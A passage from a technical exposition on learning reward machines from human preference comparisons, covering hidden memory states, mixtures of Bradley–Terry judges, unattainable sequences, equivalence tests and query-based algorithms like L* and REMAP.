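The analysis also requires the influence of past hidden states to fade quickly enough that errors in the beliefs don't build up. If the hidden state flips with probability 0.1, this condition holds only if the observation distributions of the two states overlap by more than about 92%. Observations that reveal so little about the state would make the dynamics very slow to learn. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict when the state changes slowly.

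### A judge who sees how each run turned out

Now suppose the judge watches the finished runs and responds to the returns they actually had. The learner still sees only the labels. The probability that w beats w′ is then an average over the hidden paths,

P(w preferred to w′) = E[σ(β(G(w) − G(w′)))],

where G(w) and G(w′) are now random. Because the sigmoid is curved, this average depends on more than the two expected returns.

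The flip and decay machines now produce verdicts at different rates when a two-step run is compared with a one-step run, which always has return 1. Under the flip machine, the two-step run has return 2 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Under the decay machine, it has return 2 with probability 0.8 and 1.5 with probability 0.2. With β = 1, the longer run wins 70.8% of the time under the flip machine and 70.9% under the decay machine, so telling them apart would take several hundred thousand verdicts. With β = 5, the figures are 94.4% and 97.9%, and a few hundred verdicts are enough. An inconsistent judge, with small β, is less useful here because the sigmoid is nearly straight, so the win rate depends almost entirely on the average return, which is 1.9 for both machines.

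If some runs have a certain return, the learner can use them as references to recover the whole distribution of an uncertain one. Take β = 1, and suppose a run has return gᵢ with probability pᵢ, for k different values of gᵢ. Its chance of beating a run with certain return c is

F(y) = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ/(xᵢ + y), where xᵢ = exp(gᵢ) and y = exp(c).

If another distribution with at most k values gives the function F*, then F − F* is a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial of degree at most 2k − 1. Both functions equal 1 at y = 0. If they also agree at 2k − 1 references with different returns, the polynomial has 2k roots, which is more than its degree allows unless it is zero everywhere. The functions are then identical, so the two distributions have the same returns with the same probabilities.

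In the building, trips through the door with a reliable left key serve as references with returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. The table shows how often "right key, door, door" beats them when β = 1.

| Return of the reference | right key worth ½ per passage | right key a dud half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 31% |

The poor key always gives a return of 1, while the unreliable one gives 0 or 2. Verdicts from comparisons with the references 0 and 2 distinguish the two keys.

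Even the full distribution of every return doesn't fully determine the memory. For example, whether a key works could be decided at random either when the agent picks it up or when the agent first tries the door. Both cases give the same distribution of returns, but only the first machine needs a state for a key that will fail. Reward shifting also can't be detected when every run finishes with "end", because it doesn't change the total reward on any hidden path.

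### When the hidden state belongs to the judge

So far each trajectory has had its own hidden path. If the hidden state is instead the judge's taste or mood, and stays the same during a comparison, it affects both trajectories together. The probability of a verdict is then

P(w preferred to w′) = Σₖ πₖ σ(β(Gₖ(w) − Gₖ(w′))),

where πₖ is the probability that the judge is in state k, and Gₖ gives the returns as seen from that state. Statisticians call this a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. They usually think of the states as types of people, but the formula is the same.

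A mixture of preferences may be impossible to recover even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives an example. Suppose half the judges have one set of preferences and the other half have exactly the opposite. Since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, every comparison comes out 50–50 whatever the preferences are, just as it would if the judges tossed coins.

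Chidambaram and colleagues address this by having each judge choose the best of three options. Suppose the options have returns of 1, 0 and −1 for half the judges and −1, 0 and 1 for the rest. With β = 1, the middle option wins 24.5% of the time and the others 37.8% each. Judges who choose at random would pick each option a third of the time, so the middle option's lower share distinguishes two opposed groups from random choice. They rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and co-authors, which shows that one such choice from each of infinitely many people identifies the distribution of tastes if rewards are linear in known features and the options vary enough.

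The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the estimates may improve very slowly as data is added. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification of the distribution function and quantiles is "irregular" in this model, so estimates of them cannot improve at the usual 1/√N rate. This result assumes that tastes vary continuously, so it may not apply to a judge with a few discrete states.

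Exactly opposite camps of equal size are a special case, and most mixtures of two types can be recovered from pairs alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models on at least five items is generically identifiable, up to swapping the types. Five is also the smallest number of items for which there are at least as many pairs as unknowns. Five items give ten pairs and nine unknowns (four return differences for each type and one mixing probability), while four items give only six pairs and seven unknowns. To show that ten pairs are enough, Zhang and colleagues checked one concrete case with computer algebra and used a theorem that extends the result to almost all others. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, this closed a long-standing gap, but many other cases are still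 open.

As with hidden Markov models, the exceptions could include every model of interest. In a reward machine with a few states, the returns of all trajectories depend on one another and are often small whole numbers.

Richer answers can remove the exceptions. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) studies judges who rank options by repeatedly choosing the best of those that remain, with Bradley–Terry odds at each choice. For two types of judge, an ordered list of each judge's top two options is not enough to identify the mixture. An ordered top three or a full ranking of four options is enough, and the mixture is then strictly identifiable, not just generically.

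A learner that ignores the types and fits a single return function can even rank two trajectories in the wrong order. Suppose 70% of judges value w 1 point higher than w′ and 30% value it 3 points lower. Then w is worth 0.2 points less on average, but with β = 1 it wins 52.6% of comparisons, because the sigmoid compresses the minority's strong preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, even with only two options and two types, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from such comparisons without information about who gave each verdict.

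### Several verdicts from the same hidden state

Knowing who gave each verdict helps because it can provide several observations of one hidden state. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many such observations are needed to rank options by their average value.

Let q be the probability that a judge in a given state prefers w. The chance that k verdicts from that state all favour w is qᵏ. So if the learner collects d verdicts on one pair from each judge, it can find the averages of q, q², …, q^d over all judges. What it wants is the average difference in return, which is the average log-odds divided by β. The log-odds can be written as a series,

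log(q/(1 − q)) = Σ (qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

and the averages supply the first d terms. The rest of the series shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the smallest gap between two options' average values is Δ, the number of repeats therefore only has to grow like log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate, although one of theirs, which stops at random, needs only a constant number of repeats on average.

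The same averages can recover the hidden states. If the judge has k possible states, the first 2k − 1 averages determine the value of q in each state and how common each state is. For two states, this takes three verdicts, as in the three-observation theorem.

Few datasets contain that many. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Repeats also have to be independent given the hidden state, as Aiyer and Shao assume, but someone who sees the same pair twice in a minute will probably repeat the first answer.

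If the judge's state changes between comparisons but tends to persist, successive verdicts on the same pair follow a hidden Markov model. The earlier judge says yes 90% of the time in one mood and 40% in the other. If "yes" now means "I prefer w to w′", we can determine both rates and how often the mood switches by collecting many runs of three successive verdicts. With β = 1, the log-odds of each rate equal the difference in value, so w is worth 2.20 more than w′ in one mood and 0.41 less in the other.

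To learn about another pair, the learner can put it between two showings of the first pair. It already knows how the outer verdicts depend on the mood, so it only has to solve linear equations for the new pair's rates in each mood. Reusing the first pair also ensures that "mood 1" means the same mood for every pair.

All the conditions of the theorems still apply, and comparisons add another limitation. If a lenient mood adds the same amount to the return of every trajectory, that amount cancels in each comparison, so the mood affects ratings of single clips but not comparison verdicts.

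### Feedback during a run

People can also give feedback at several steps of one run, which provides several observations of the memory path inside it. Suppose a judge with β = 5 compares the reward at each step with that of a reference run whose reward is always 0.5. Verdicts on single steps can't distinguish the flip machine from the decay machine, because the machine's run wins equally often under both at every step, including 83.9% of the time at step 2 and 77.1% at step 3. But the probability that it wins at both of these steps is 69.9% under the flip machine and 67.1% under the decay machine. If the flip machine's state were drawn independently at each step, with the same probabilities as before, this figure would be 64.7%.

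For full recovery, one can repeat a single label, so that the same transition matrix applies at every step, and wait until the distribution over memory states no longer depends on the initial state. The flip machine then meets the conditions of the three-observation theorem, but the decay machine doesn't because it eventually settles permanently in one state.

It matters that the reference has no hidden memory. If both runs come from the flip machine, the hidden state behind a verdict is a pair of memory states. The verdict is 50–50 when both runs are in the state with reward 1 and also when both are in the state with reward 0. Two of the four pairs have the same emission distribution, so the theorems no longer guarantee recovery.

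*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of feedback during a run. The learner observes the environment's states and its own actions. The person giving feedback also has an internal state, such as being amused or frustrated by a text so far, whose probabilities can depend on the entire history, including earlier internal states. At certain steps, the current situation, action and internal state determine a reward, and the person gives noisy feedback on it. In the comparison version, two runs proceed side by side, and the feedback at each of these steps depends on the difference between their rewards.

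Kausik and colleagues prove that one can replace the rule for how internal states evolve with something simpler, the probability of each internal state given the observed history, without changing any policy's expected return. This works because the expected return is a sum, and each term depends only on the probabilities for its own step. Their remark that the original rule can never be learnt, since no one sees the internal states, is too pessimistic if feedback arrives at several steps. The flip machine and its independently drawn version have the same probabilities at each step, yet the verdicts at steps 2 and 3 distinguish them. The replacement is safe for choosing a policy, but it discards the part of the memory that repeated feedback could reveal.

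Kausik and colleagues assume in their algorithms that the observed history determines the internal state, so the memory is no longer random. They prove upper bounds on the reward lost during learning and on the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy. When the feedback is comparisons, they count the losses of both runs, because a learner that only maximized its wins would compare a good policy with a terrible one. None of these bounds guarantees that the learner recovers the internal states.

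Kausik and colleagues show how valuable feedback during a run can be. In a combination lock with H digits and A options for each, a learner that hears a click after every correct digit can find the digits one at a time, and their measure of difficulty equals A. If feedback comes only at the end, the measure is at least A^H − 2, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. For ten digits with four options each, the measure rises from 4 to more than a million.

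## Histories the data never reach, and states that differ only slightly

Showing that two histories need separate memory states requires observing the same continuation after both. The merging rules for deterministic memory relied on the assumption that the environment could produce every sequence of labels. Most environments can't, and most datasets contain only a small share of the possible sequences. Two memory states can look alike because the data contain no run that would distinguish them, or because the difference between them is too small to detect given the noise in the verdicts.

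### Sequences the environment can produce

Xu and colleagues call a trajectory attainable if each of its steps has a positive probability. A label sequence is attainable if some attainable trajectory produces it.

Suppose the building's door leads to the street and locks behind the agent, which ends the run, so the sequence "left key, door" is attainable but "left key, door, door" isn't. A reward machine in which keys last forever then gives the same rewards on every attainable sequence as one in which they snap after one use. No data from this building can distinguish the two machines, and both describe its rewards correctly.

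In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the last reward machine inferred in a typical run also differed from the true one but agreed with it on every attainable sequence. Their method alternates between training a simulated car and inferring a new machine from rewards that contradict the current one. The car must reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules. It must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road, and it must not stop on a priority road. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) list unvisited transitions as one of the two main challenges of learning a reward machine from behaviour, and they define equivalence relative to one environment.

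The earlier limit of n₁ + n₂ − 1 labels for separating two machines with n₁ and n₂ states assumed that every sequence is attainable. With a restricted environment, the shortest attainable sequence that separates them can be longer, because the agent may have to cross the whole building to make the test. Xu and colleagues prove that if two machines disagree on some attainable sequence, they disagree on one of at most

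2ᵐ(n₁ + n₂ + 2) − 1

labels, where m is the number of environment states.

The proof reduces the problem to ordinary automata. A label sequence usually doesn't determine where the agent is, but it does determine the set of places where the agent could be, and there are at most 2ᵐ such sets. For the first reward machine, the proof uses an automaton that reads pairs of a label and a reward. Its state records the current set of places and the state of the reward machine, and it rejects if the label can't occur there or the reward is wrong. This automaton needs at most 2ᵐ(n₁ + 1) states, and a similar one for the second reward machine needs at most 2ᵐ(n₂ + 1). Adding the two sizes and subtracting 1, as in the ordinary limit, gives the bound.

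For ten environment states and machines with three and two states, the bound is 7,167 labels, and it grows quickly. The method of Xu and colleagues is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if episodes last at least 2ᵐ⁺¹(n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n is the number of states in the true machine. On a 9 by 12 office grid with a four-state machine, that is more than 10³³ steps. Their office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps, and the agent still learned the best policy within 150,000 training steps.

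A different argument gives a bound that isn't exponential. Suppose we run the environment and both reward machines together, recording the agent's place and the two memory states at each step. The shortest run that ends in a disagreement can't visit the same triple twice before its last step, because cutting out the loop would leave a shorter run with the same ending. It therefore has at most m·n₁·n₂ steps, which is 60 in the example. (Shehab and colleagues use a similar argument to get a bound of the same form for learning from behaviour.) The bound also applies to comparisons if people can compare unfinished runs, because those comparisons reveal the reward of each step.

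### Runs that nobody collected

An environment may allow a sequence that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose all the runs come from an agent that already knows the task and always fetches a key before it goes to the door. "Door" then never occurs without an earlier key, so a machine with one memory state that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent goes through the door fits all the comparisons. An agent trained on that machine would go straight to the door without the key and get no reward under the true reward function.

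An observer who knew the agent was optimal could at least ask why it bothered with the key. Skalse and colleagues explain that an optimal agent's behaviour limits the rewards in places it could reach but doesn't visit, because those rewards must not make it worth leaving its route. Verdicts on the agent's runs don't limit those rewards in this way.

Murjani studies how the behaviour policy, the rule that chooses actions during data collection, restricts what the data can reveal. The environment has a finite hidden memory, and the probabilities of the next observation depend on the memory state and the agent's action. Two models are equivalent relative to a behaviour policy if they give the same probability to the observations in every history the policy can generate. Data collected under that policy therefore never shift the odds between the two models.

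Murjani gives the example of a freight planner who, after a late delivery, sends nothing on that route during the next period. The planner's data include many trips on the route, some of them late, but they can't show whether delays last into the next period, because no shipments use the route then. Sending one shipment right after a delay would settle the question.

Data can visit every memory state and still fail to identify the true model. Murjani shows this with a small maze in which the agent can wait or run. Waiting always produces "left" or "right" with equal probability. In the first model, the memory state stores the first observation, and running to the far end reveals it again. In the second model, the maze has no memory, and running also produces "left" or "right" with equal probability. If the agent always waits, the first model's memory state is "left" in half the trajectories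 and "right" in the other half, so the data visit both. But the observations have the same probabilities under either model, so the data can't distinguish the two. One run to the far end could distinguish them. If the agent waits and sees "left", then runs and sees "right", that history has probability 0 under the first model and ¼ under the second.

The same thing happens in the building if the agent picks up keys but never tries the door. The runs visit both "no key" and "has key", but every return is 0, so every comparison is 50–50.

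### A test for two stated models

Murjani also gives an algorithm that decides whether two models are equivalent relative to a policy. It runs them side by side and explores the pairs of memory states they can reach together:

1. Begin with the two start states.
2. For each action the policy can take, check whether the models give different probabilities for the next observation. If they do, stop and report this pair of states and this action.
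3. Otherwise, follow every possible observation to the next pair of states, and repeat step 2 for each pair not yet visited.

If the search runs out of pairs, the models are equivalent relative to the policy for runs of any length. If it stops early, it returns the missing experiment, and the search order ensures that no shorter experiment would work. The running time is proportional to n₁ × n₂ × the number of actions × the number of observations, since the search visits each pair once.

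The search looks for a single step on which the models differ, rather than a whole history to which they assign different probabilities. This is because a history's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and different factors can give the same product, as in ½ × ⅔ and ⅓ × 1. In general, no finite automaton can recognise the histories on which two such products differ.

The basic version assumes the same actions are available after every history. The freight planner's rule violates this, but it depends only on whether the last delivery was late, so one can add that fact to the pair of states and search as before. If the available actions depend on the history in a way that no finite automaton can track, the method doesn't apply.

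Murjani checked the algorithm on 3,700 pairs of models, 2,500 random and 1,200 equivalent by construction. Its result matched a brute-force comparison of all histories up to a fixed length every time. It certified that two models with about a million joint states were equivalent in less than five seconds.

The algorithm can also check an assumption that earlier work on learning guarantees left unchecked. In 2023 Cipollone and co-authors proved that a good policy for such environments can be learned from fixed data, assuming that whenever the behaviour policy can reach two different memory states at the same time step, the probabilities of what follows differ by at least some positive amount μ₀. The data required grows like 1/μ₀. Murjani calculated μ₀ exactly for the waiting policy in the maze and for one policy in each of three other small environments. It was zero in three of the four, so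 the guarantee didn't apply there. In the fourth, a rotating maze, the assumption held only because the policy reached a single memory state at each step, so there were no two states to compare, and the policy's data still couldn't separate the two models under test. Adding the missing experiment made μ₀ positive in all four.

More exploration is not always better. In one environment, a slot machine pays out fully only after the agent pulls arm 1 and then arm 2, and the original policy never pulls arm 2. A policy that pulls arm 2 half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of producing a three-step history that separates the two models, but one that always pulls arm 2 has no chance because it never pulls arm 1 first. In a corridor where the only informative action comes at step d, random actions find it with probability about 2⁻ᵈ, whereas a planned experiment finds it every time. In the four small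 environments, which need only two to four steps, Murjani found that planned experiments did no better than random actions.

The method's main limit is that someone has to write down both models first. A designer who suspects that judges care which room a key came from can write one machine for each possibility and run the test. But the test can't reveal a third machine that nobody thought of. It also remains an open question whether a dataset singles out one model from a whole class.

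### Comparisons in place of observations

In Murjani's setting, the data show what happened at every step, so a single disagreement that the policy can reach is enough to tell two machines apart. But comparisons of finished runs show only differences in total reward, and a later disagreement can cancel an earlier one, as happened with the prompt and delayed machines that reward picking up cans.

Let D(w) be the return of run w under the first machine minus its return under the second. If β is known and the comparisons link all the runs, the two machines are indistinguishable from those comparisons exactly when D is the same for every run.

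A search like Murjani's can decide whether comparisons separate two reward machines. The search follows the environment and both machines together through every run that the policy can produce, ignoring dead ends from which no run can finish. When it first reaches a combination of place and memory states, it records the value of D so far. If another path reaches the same combination with a different value, the two paths can continue in the same way and finish with different values of D, so the comparisons separate the machines. If this never happens and all runs finish with the same D, no comparison can separate them. The search checks each transition once and needs the same condition on the policy as before.

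For the two can machines, D rises to 1 at a pickup and falls back to 0 at the next move. D is 1 whenever the delayed machine has a reward pending and 0 otherwise. Every closed run finishes with D = 0, so the search correctly finds that comparisons can't separate the machines, although single-step rewards would.

Comparisons also reveal nothing if all the runs have the same return. In the building whose door locks behind the agent, a competent agent always gets a key, leaves and earns 1. Someone who observed the rewards would see that they arrive at the door, but comparisons of these runs would all be ties, so someone who had only those couldn't tell that the door matters.

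### Several smallest machines

With complete data, inseparability is transitive, so histories fall into classes. If x is inseparable from y, and y from z, then x is inseparable from z. This can fail when the data have gaps.

Take the original building, where the agent can use the door repeatedly, but suppose the right room now locks behind anyone who takes its key. The agent then stays inside for the rest of the run, so "door" never follows "right key". People can compare unfinished runs, so the learner knows the reward of each step that occurs:

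| History so far | reward for "nothing" | reward for "door" |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| left key | 0 | 1 |
| right key | 0 | never occurs |

The data separate the empty history from "left key", but they don't separate "right key" from either one. The learner can therefore merge "right key" with either of the others, but not with both. The right key opens the door in one of the resulting machines and is useless in the other.

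The learner has a similar choice for an agent that takes the left key first and then the right one, since that agent also ends up locked in. These two choices, with two options each, give four machines with two states. All four fit every comparison, and none is a renaming of another. No machine with one state fits, so all four are as small as possible. Earlier, a limit on the length of runs similarly left open whether a key snaps after its first use.

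Two teams can therefore no longer tell whether they have learned equivalent machines by numbering the states in order of appearance. Their tables may differ even though both are correct for the environment, so the teams have to run the machines side by side to check whether they agree on the attainable sequences.

With complete data, partition refinement found the smallest machine quickly because every split it made was necessary. When the data have gaps, the learner has to choose which states to merge, and one choice can rule out others. Merging two states also requires merging the states that follow them, and those may conflict several steps later. Circuit designers have studied this problem since the 1950s because circuit specifications often leave some outputs undefined. They call such a machine incompletely specified.

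*Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for a valid set of groups. Every state must belong to at least one group, all states in a group must allow a common output for each input, and each input must take all states in a group into a single next group. Groups may overlap, so one original state can have several counterparts in the smaller machine. In the paper's worked example, seven states reduce to three, and two of the seven can each be placed in either one group or several.

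Pfleeger (1973) proved in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* that deciding whether k states are enough is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The problem is NP-complete both when the designer may only fill in the missing entries and when one state may also split into several.

A later result fits reward machines more closely. Larrauri and Bloem (2021), in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy machines*, study a machine that receives all its inputs from another machine, much as a reward machine receives its labels from the environment. They look for the smallest replacement for the receiving machine that gives the same outputs on every sequence the other machine can send. Finding it is NP-hard even if both machines are fully known, so noise and a shortage of data aren't the source of the difficulty. Running the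 machines together is again a fast way to check a proposed replacement.

Problems of moderate size are still manageable. Larrauri and Bloem first work out which pairs of states can't be merged, then give the rest of the problem to a general-purpose logic solver. In tests on random machines, this method solved every case in under a minute, while using the solver more directly solved no case with 12 or more states within ten minutes.

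### Differences too small to detect

Even if the data contain the right continuation after both histories, noise can hide the difference. The merging test compares two log-odds, each estimated from repeated verdicts on one pair of runs. If the first run of a pair wins with probability p, the log-odds estimated from N verdicts have a standard error of about

1/√(Np(1 − p)),

which is 2/√N when p is close to ½. The difference between two independent estimates then has a standard error of √(4/N + 4/N) = √(8/N).

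Suppose the two histories differ by Δ in what the continuation adds to the return, so that the true gap between the log-odds is βΔ. This gap equals two standard errors when

N = 32/(βΔ)².

If βΔ = 0.1, each pair needs 3,200 comparisons, or 6,400 in all, because the learner must distinguish a 50% win rate from 52.5%. Halving either β or Δ quadruples the number of comparisons.

The figure of 3,200 is optimistic in several ways. With that many comparisons, the estimated gap still falls short of two standard errors half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 6,300 per pair. Lopsided pairs are less informative, so if the better run in both pairs wins about 95% of the time, reaching two standard errors takes about 17,700 comparisons per pair. A learner that runs 100 such tests on states that are the same will also wrongly split the states in four or five of the tests. Raising the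 threshold to 3.5 standard errors brings the chance of any false split below 5%, but a gap of 0.1 then needs 9,800 comparisons per pair.

The task can be much easier if the environment lets a small difference in reward add up. Suppose β = 1 and each passage through the door is worth 1 with the left key and 1.1 with the right one. If the agent can use the door ten times, a run with the right key earns 1 more than the same run with the left key. Comparing these two runs gives log-odds of 1, while comparing two runs with different keys and no passages gives 0. About 36 comparisons of each pair are enough to detect this difference. If the first passage ends the run, the gap is only 0.1.

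Noise can make inseparability non-transitive even without gaps in the data. Suppose the same test gives estimated log-odds of 0, 0.08 and 0.16 after three histories, each from 3,200 comparisons. Adjacent estimates are too close to separate, but the first and third differ by more than two standard errors. The learner again has to choose which states to merge.

Murjani faces the same problem when the probabilities in the two models are estimated from data. Two estimates of the same probability almost never agree exactly, so the algorithm would nearly always report a difference. The solution is to ignore differences smaller than some tolerance τ. The same reasoning applies to log-odds. Let η be the largest error in any estimate and γ the smallest gap between quantities that actually differ. Estimates of equal quantities are at most 2η apart, and estimates of unequal quantities are at least γ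 − 2η apart. Any tolerance between these bounds gives the right answer, and such a tolerance exists if η is less than γ/4.

In Murjani's simulations with 600 trajectories per model, η was between 0.07 and 0.10 and γ was 0.5, and every tolerance tested inside the window gave the correct answer. Preference data may have much smaller gaps. If γ = 0.1, each log-odds has to be correct to within 0.025, and getting two standard errors down to that size takes 25,600 comparisons per pair. The learner also doesn't know γ in advance, so a test that finds no difference can't show that two memory states are the same, only that any difference is probably small.

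### When an unseen difference matters

If two machines give the same return on every attainable run, every policy has the same expected return under both, so either is safe for training in that environment. Xu and colleagues can therefore guarantee an optimal policy without recovering the true machine. Their agent keeps trying random actions, so every attainable sequence up to the length of an episode eventually occurs.

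Small differences can reduce the true return only by a limited amount if the environment stays the same. Suppose the learned machine's returns minus the true returns vary by at most e over all attainable runs. The best policy for the learned machine then has a true return at most e below that of the true best policy. This is because its learned return is at least as high as the true best policy's, and the error can favour it by at most e. If the learner merges the two keys in the last example and values every passage at 1, e is 0.3 for runs with up to three passages and 5 for runs with up to 50.

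Agreement between the machines on the runs in the dataset isn't enough. The one-state machine that rewards every passage was consistent with all the competent agent's runs, but a newly trained agent could produce a run outside the dataset, even in the same building.

A new environment can have the same effect even if the original data covered every attainable sequence. Suppose the owner repairs the lock on the right room, so that "right key, door" becomes attainable. The label set hasn't changed, but machines that used to agree now give different returns. Suppose also that the agent has time to fetch only one key, and that the right room is closer to the door. With the left key it can use the door three times, and with the right key five times. The old comparisons allow two possibilities:

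| The agent takes | Return if the right key works | Return if the right key is useless |
|---|---|---|
| the left key | 3 | 3 |
| the right key | 5 | 0 |

The best choice depends on a merge that was arbitrary in the old building. An algorithm that returns the first smallest machine it finds would choose the merge without evidence.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the feedback. Their rewards have no hidden memory, but the same rule applies here. Taking the right key loses 3 if the key is useless, and taking the left key loses 2 if the right one works, so the left key is safer. An agent that takes the right key with probability 0.4 does better still, with an average loss of 1.2 in either case. About 20 comparisons of "right key, door"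 with "right key, nothing" in the repaired building would usually show whether the right key works, which would make the gamble unnecessary. With β = 1, the first run is preferred 73% of the time if the key works and 50% if it doesn't.

Lazzati and Metelli also show how uncertain a comparison between policies can remain after ordinary feedback. They simulate a person with preferences over three kinds of object on a road, and ask how much better one driving policy is than another according to those preferences. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the rewards that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't settle which policy is better. Estimating the difference as the midpoint, 0.2, limits the possible error to 0.82, whereas using an arbitrary reward that fits could give an error of 1.64.

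*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a more general result for rewards learned from behaviour. Every true reward has an alternative that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value wherever an action has different effects in the new environment. Similarly, a reward machine that fits the old data can give any reward to sequences that were previously unattainable. For example, the reward for "right key, door" could be 1, 0 or −100.

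## Learning the machine by asking for comparisons

A fixed dataset may lack a run that would distinguish two memory states, but a learner that chooses its own comparisons can request one. In 1987, Dana Angluin showed how to choose such queries for automata that accept or reject a sequence, and Hsiung and colleagues adapted the method to comparisons. Their algorithm, REMAP, recovers the minimal machine exactly, but it needs a teacher far more helpful than a human judge.

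### Angluin's table

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987), the learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the proposal is wrong.

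Membership queries alone can never identify the automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite list of answers. Equivalence queries alone eventually would, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, since the learner could propose every automaton in turn, but that could take impractically long.

Angluin's algorithm, L*, combines the two. It keeps a table with histories (prefixes) as rows and continuations (suffixes) as columns. Each entry records the answer for the history followed by the continuation. Histories with different rows need different states, and histories with equal rows share a state for the time being. The table also has a row for each history extended by one label, which shows where each transition leads. The learner proposes a machine once the table meets two conditions:

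- It is closed, meaning that every extended history has the same row as some history that already stands for a state. If one doesn't, the learner adds it as a new state.
- It is consistent, meaning that if two histories have equal rows, adding the same label to both gives equal rows again. If it doesn't, the two histories have different futures, and the learner adds a column that shows the difference.

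After a counterexample, the learner adds that sequence and all its prefixes to the histories and repairs the table again.

This is the Myhill–Nerode construction on a finite sample. Histories with different rows are inequivalent, so a minimal machine with n states never produces more than n different rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so n equivalence queries are enough. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* shows that a variant of L* needs at most n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m membership queries, where k is the number of labels and m is the maximum length of a counterexample. The variant uses binary search to find the step at which the proposed machine goes wrong on the counterexample.

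### Variables in place of values

A comparison doesn't provide a value for a table entry. It shows only that one entry is larger than another or that the two are equal. REMAP therefore puts variables in the table. It assumes that every sequence has a final output from a known finite set, such as the rewards 0 and 1. The teacher prefers the sequence with the larger final output and declares a tie if the outputs are equal. The algorithm works as follows:

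1. Give each new entry its own variable, and sort the sequences by asking for comparisons.
2. Replace variables that tie with a single variable, a step known as unification. There are then at most as many variables as possible outputs.
3. Check whether the table is closed and consistent, using variables instead of values. If it isn't, extend it and go back to step 1.
4. Read off a symbolic machine, whose states and transitions are definite but whose outputs are still variables.
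5. Use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting a list of conditions, to choose outputs that fit the recorded order.
6. Propose the resulting machine. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample and its true output. Add the sequence and its prefixes to the table, record the output, and go back to step 1.

We can run this on the two-state machine for the building, using only the labels "key" and "door". The output of a history is the reward of its last step, and the empty history has output 0.

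At first the table contains the empty history, "key" and "door". All three tie, so they share one variable, x, and the symbolic machine has one state. Suppose the solver picks x = 0. The learner then proposes a machine that never gives a reward, and the teacher answers with the counterexample "key, door", whose output is 1.

"Key, door" beats the earlier sequences, so it gets a second variable, y, with y > x and y = 1. The table is now inconsistent. The empty history and "key" have the same row, but adding "door" gives x after the first and y after the second. The learner adds a column for "door":

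| History | as it stands | followed by "door" |
|---|---|---|
| empty | x | x |
| key | x | y |
| key, door | y | y |

Every one-label extension of these histories matches one of the three rows, so the table is closed. The solver must set x = 0, because x is less than 1 and the only possible outputs are 0 and 1. The second proposal, reached after comparing 11 different sequences, is correct.

The learned machine has three states because REMAP attaches outputs to states, as in a Moore machine. The "has key" state appears twice, once for histories whose last step gave a reward and once for those whose last step didn't. Moving the outputs to the transitions makes these two states behave alike, and merging them gives the two-state reward machine.

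### What the guarantees cover

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops with the minimal machine, which is unique up to renaming. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state or fixes the value of one more output. The learner starts with one state and no known outputs, so learning a machine with n states and |O| possible outputs takes at most n + |O| − 1 equivalence queries. In the example the limit was 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the learner needed two.

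The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is again the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample adds up to m histories, so for a fixed set of labels and outputs the table has on the order of mn rows. It has at most n columns, which gives about mn² sequences. Sorting N sequences takes on the order of N ln N comparisons.

In the experiments with exact equivalence queries, the number of comparisons was close to 0.21 N ln N. A table of 1,000 sequences would therefore take about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would use 1,000 membership queries. So comparisons cost little more than direct answers if the teacher never errs. (The learner could even avoid the logarithm by comparing each new sequence with one example of each output found so far.)

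Exact equivalence queries require a teacher who can inspect a proposed machine and find any mistake in it. REMAP also has an approximate version, in which the teacher draws random sequences and checks the machine's output on each. Suppose the final machine should be wrong on at most a fraction ε of sequences, with probability at least 1 − d. The teacher then has to check at least

(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)/ε

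sequences for the k-th proposal. With ε = 1% and d = 5%, this is 369 sequences for the first proposal and 577 for the fourth. The guarantee applies only to sequences drawn in the same way. If the random sequences are usually short, the machine may be wrong on most long ones.

### Fourteen simulated tasks

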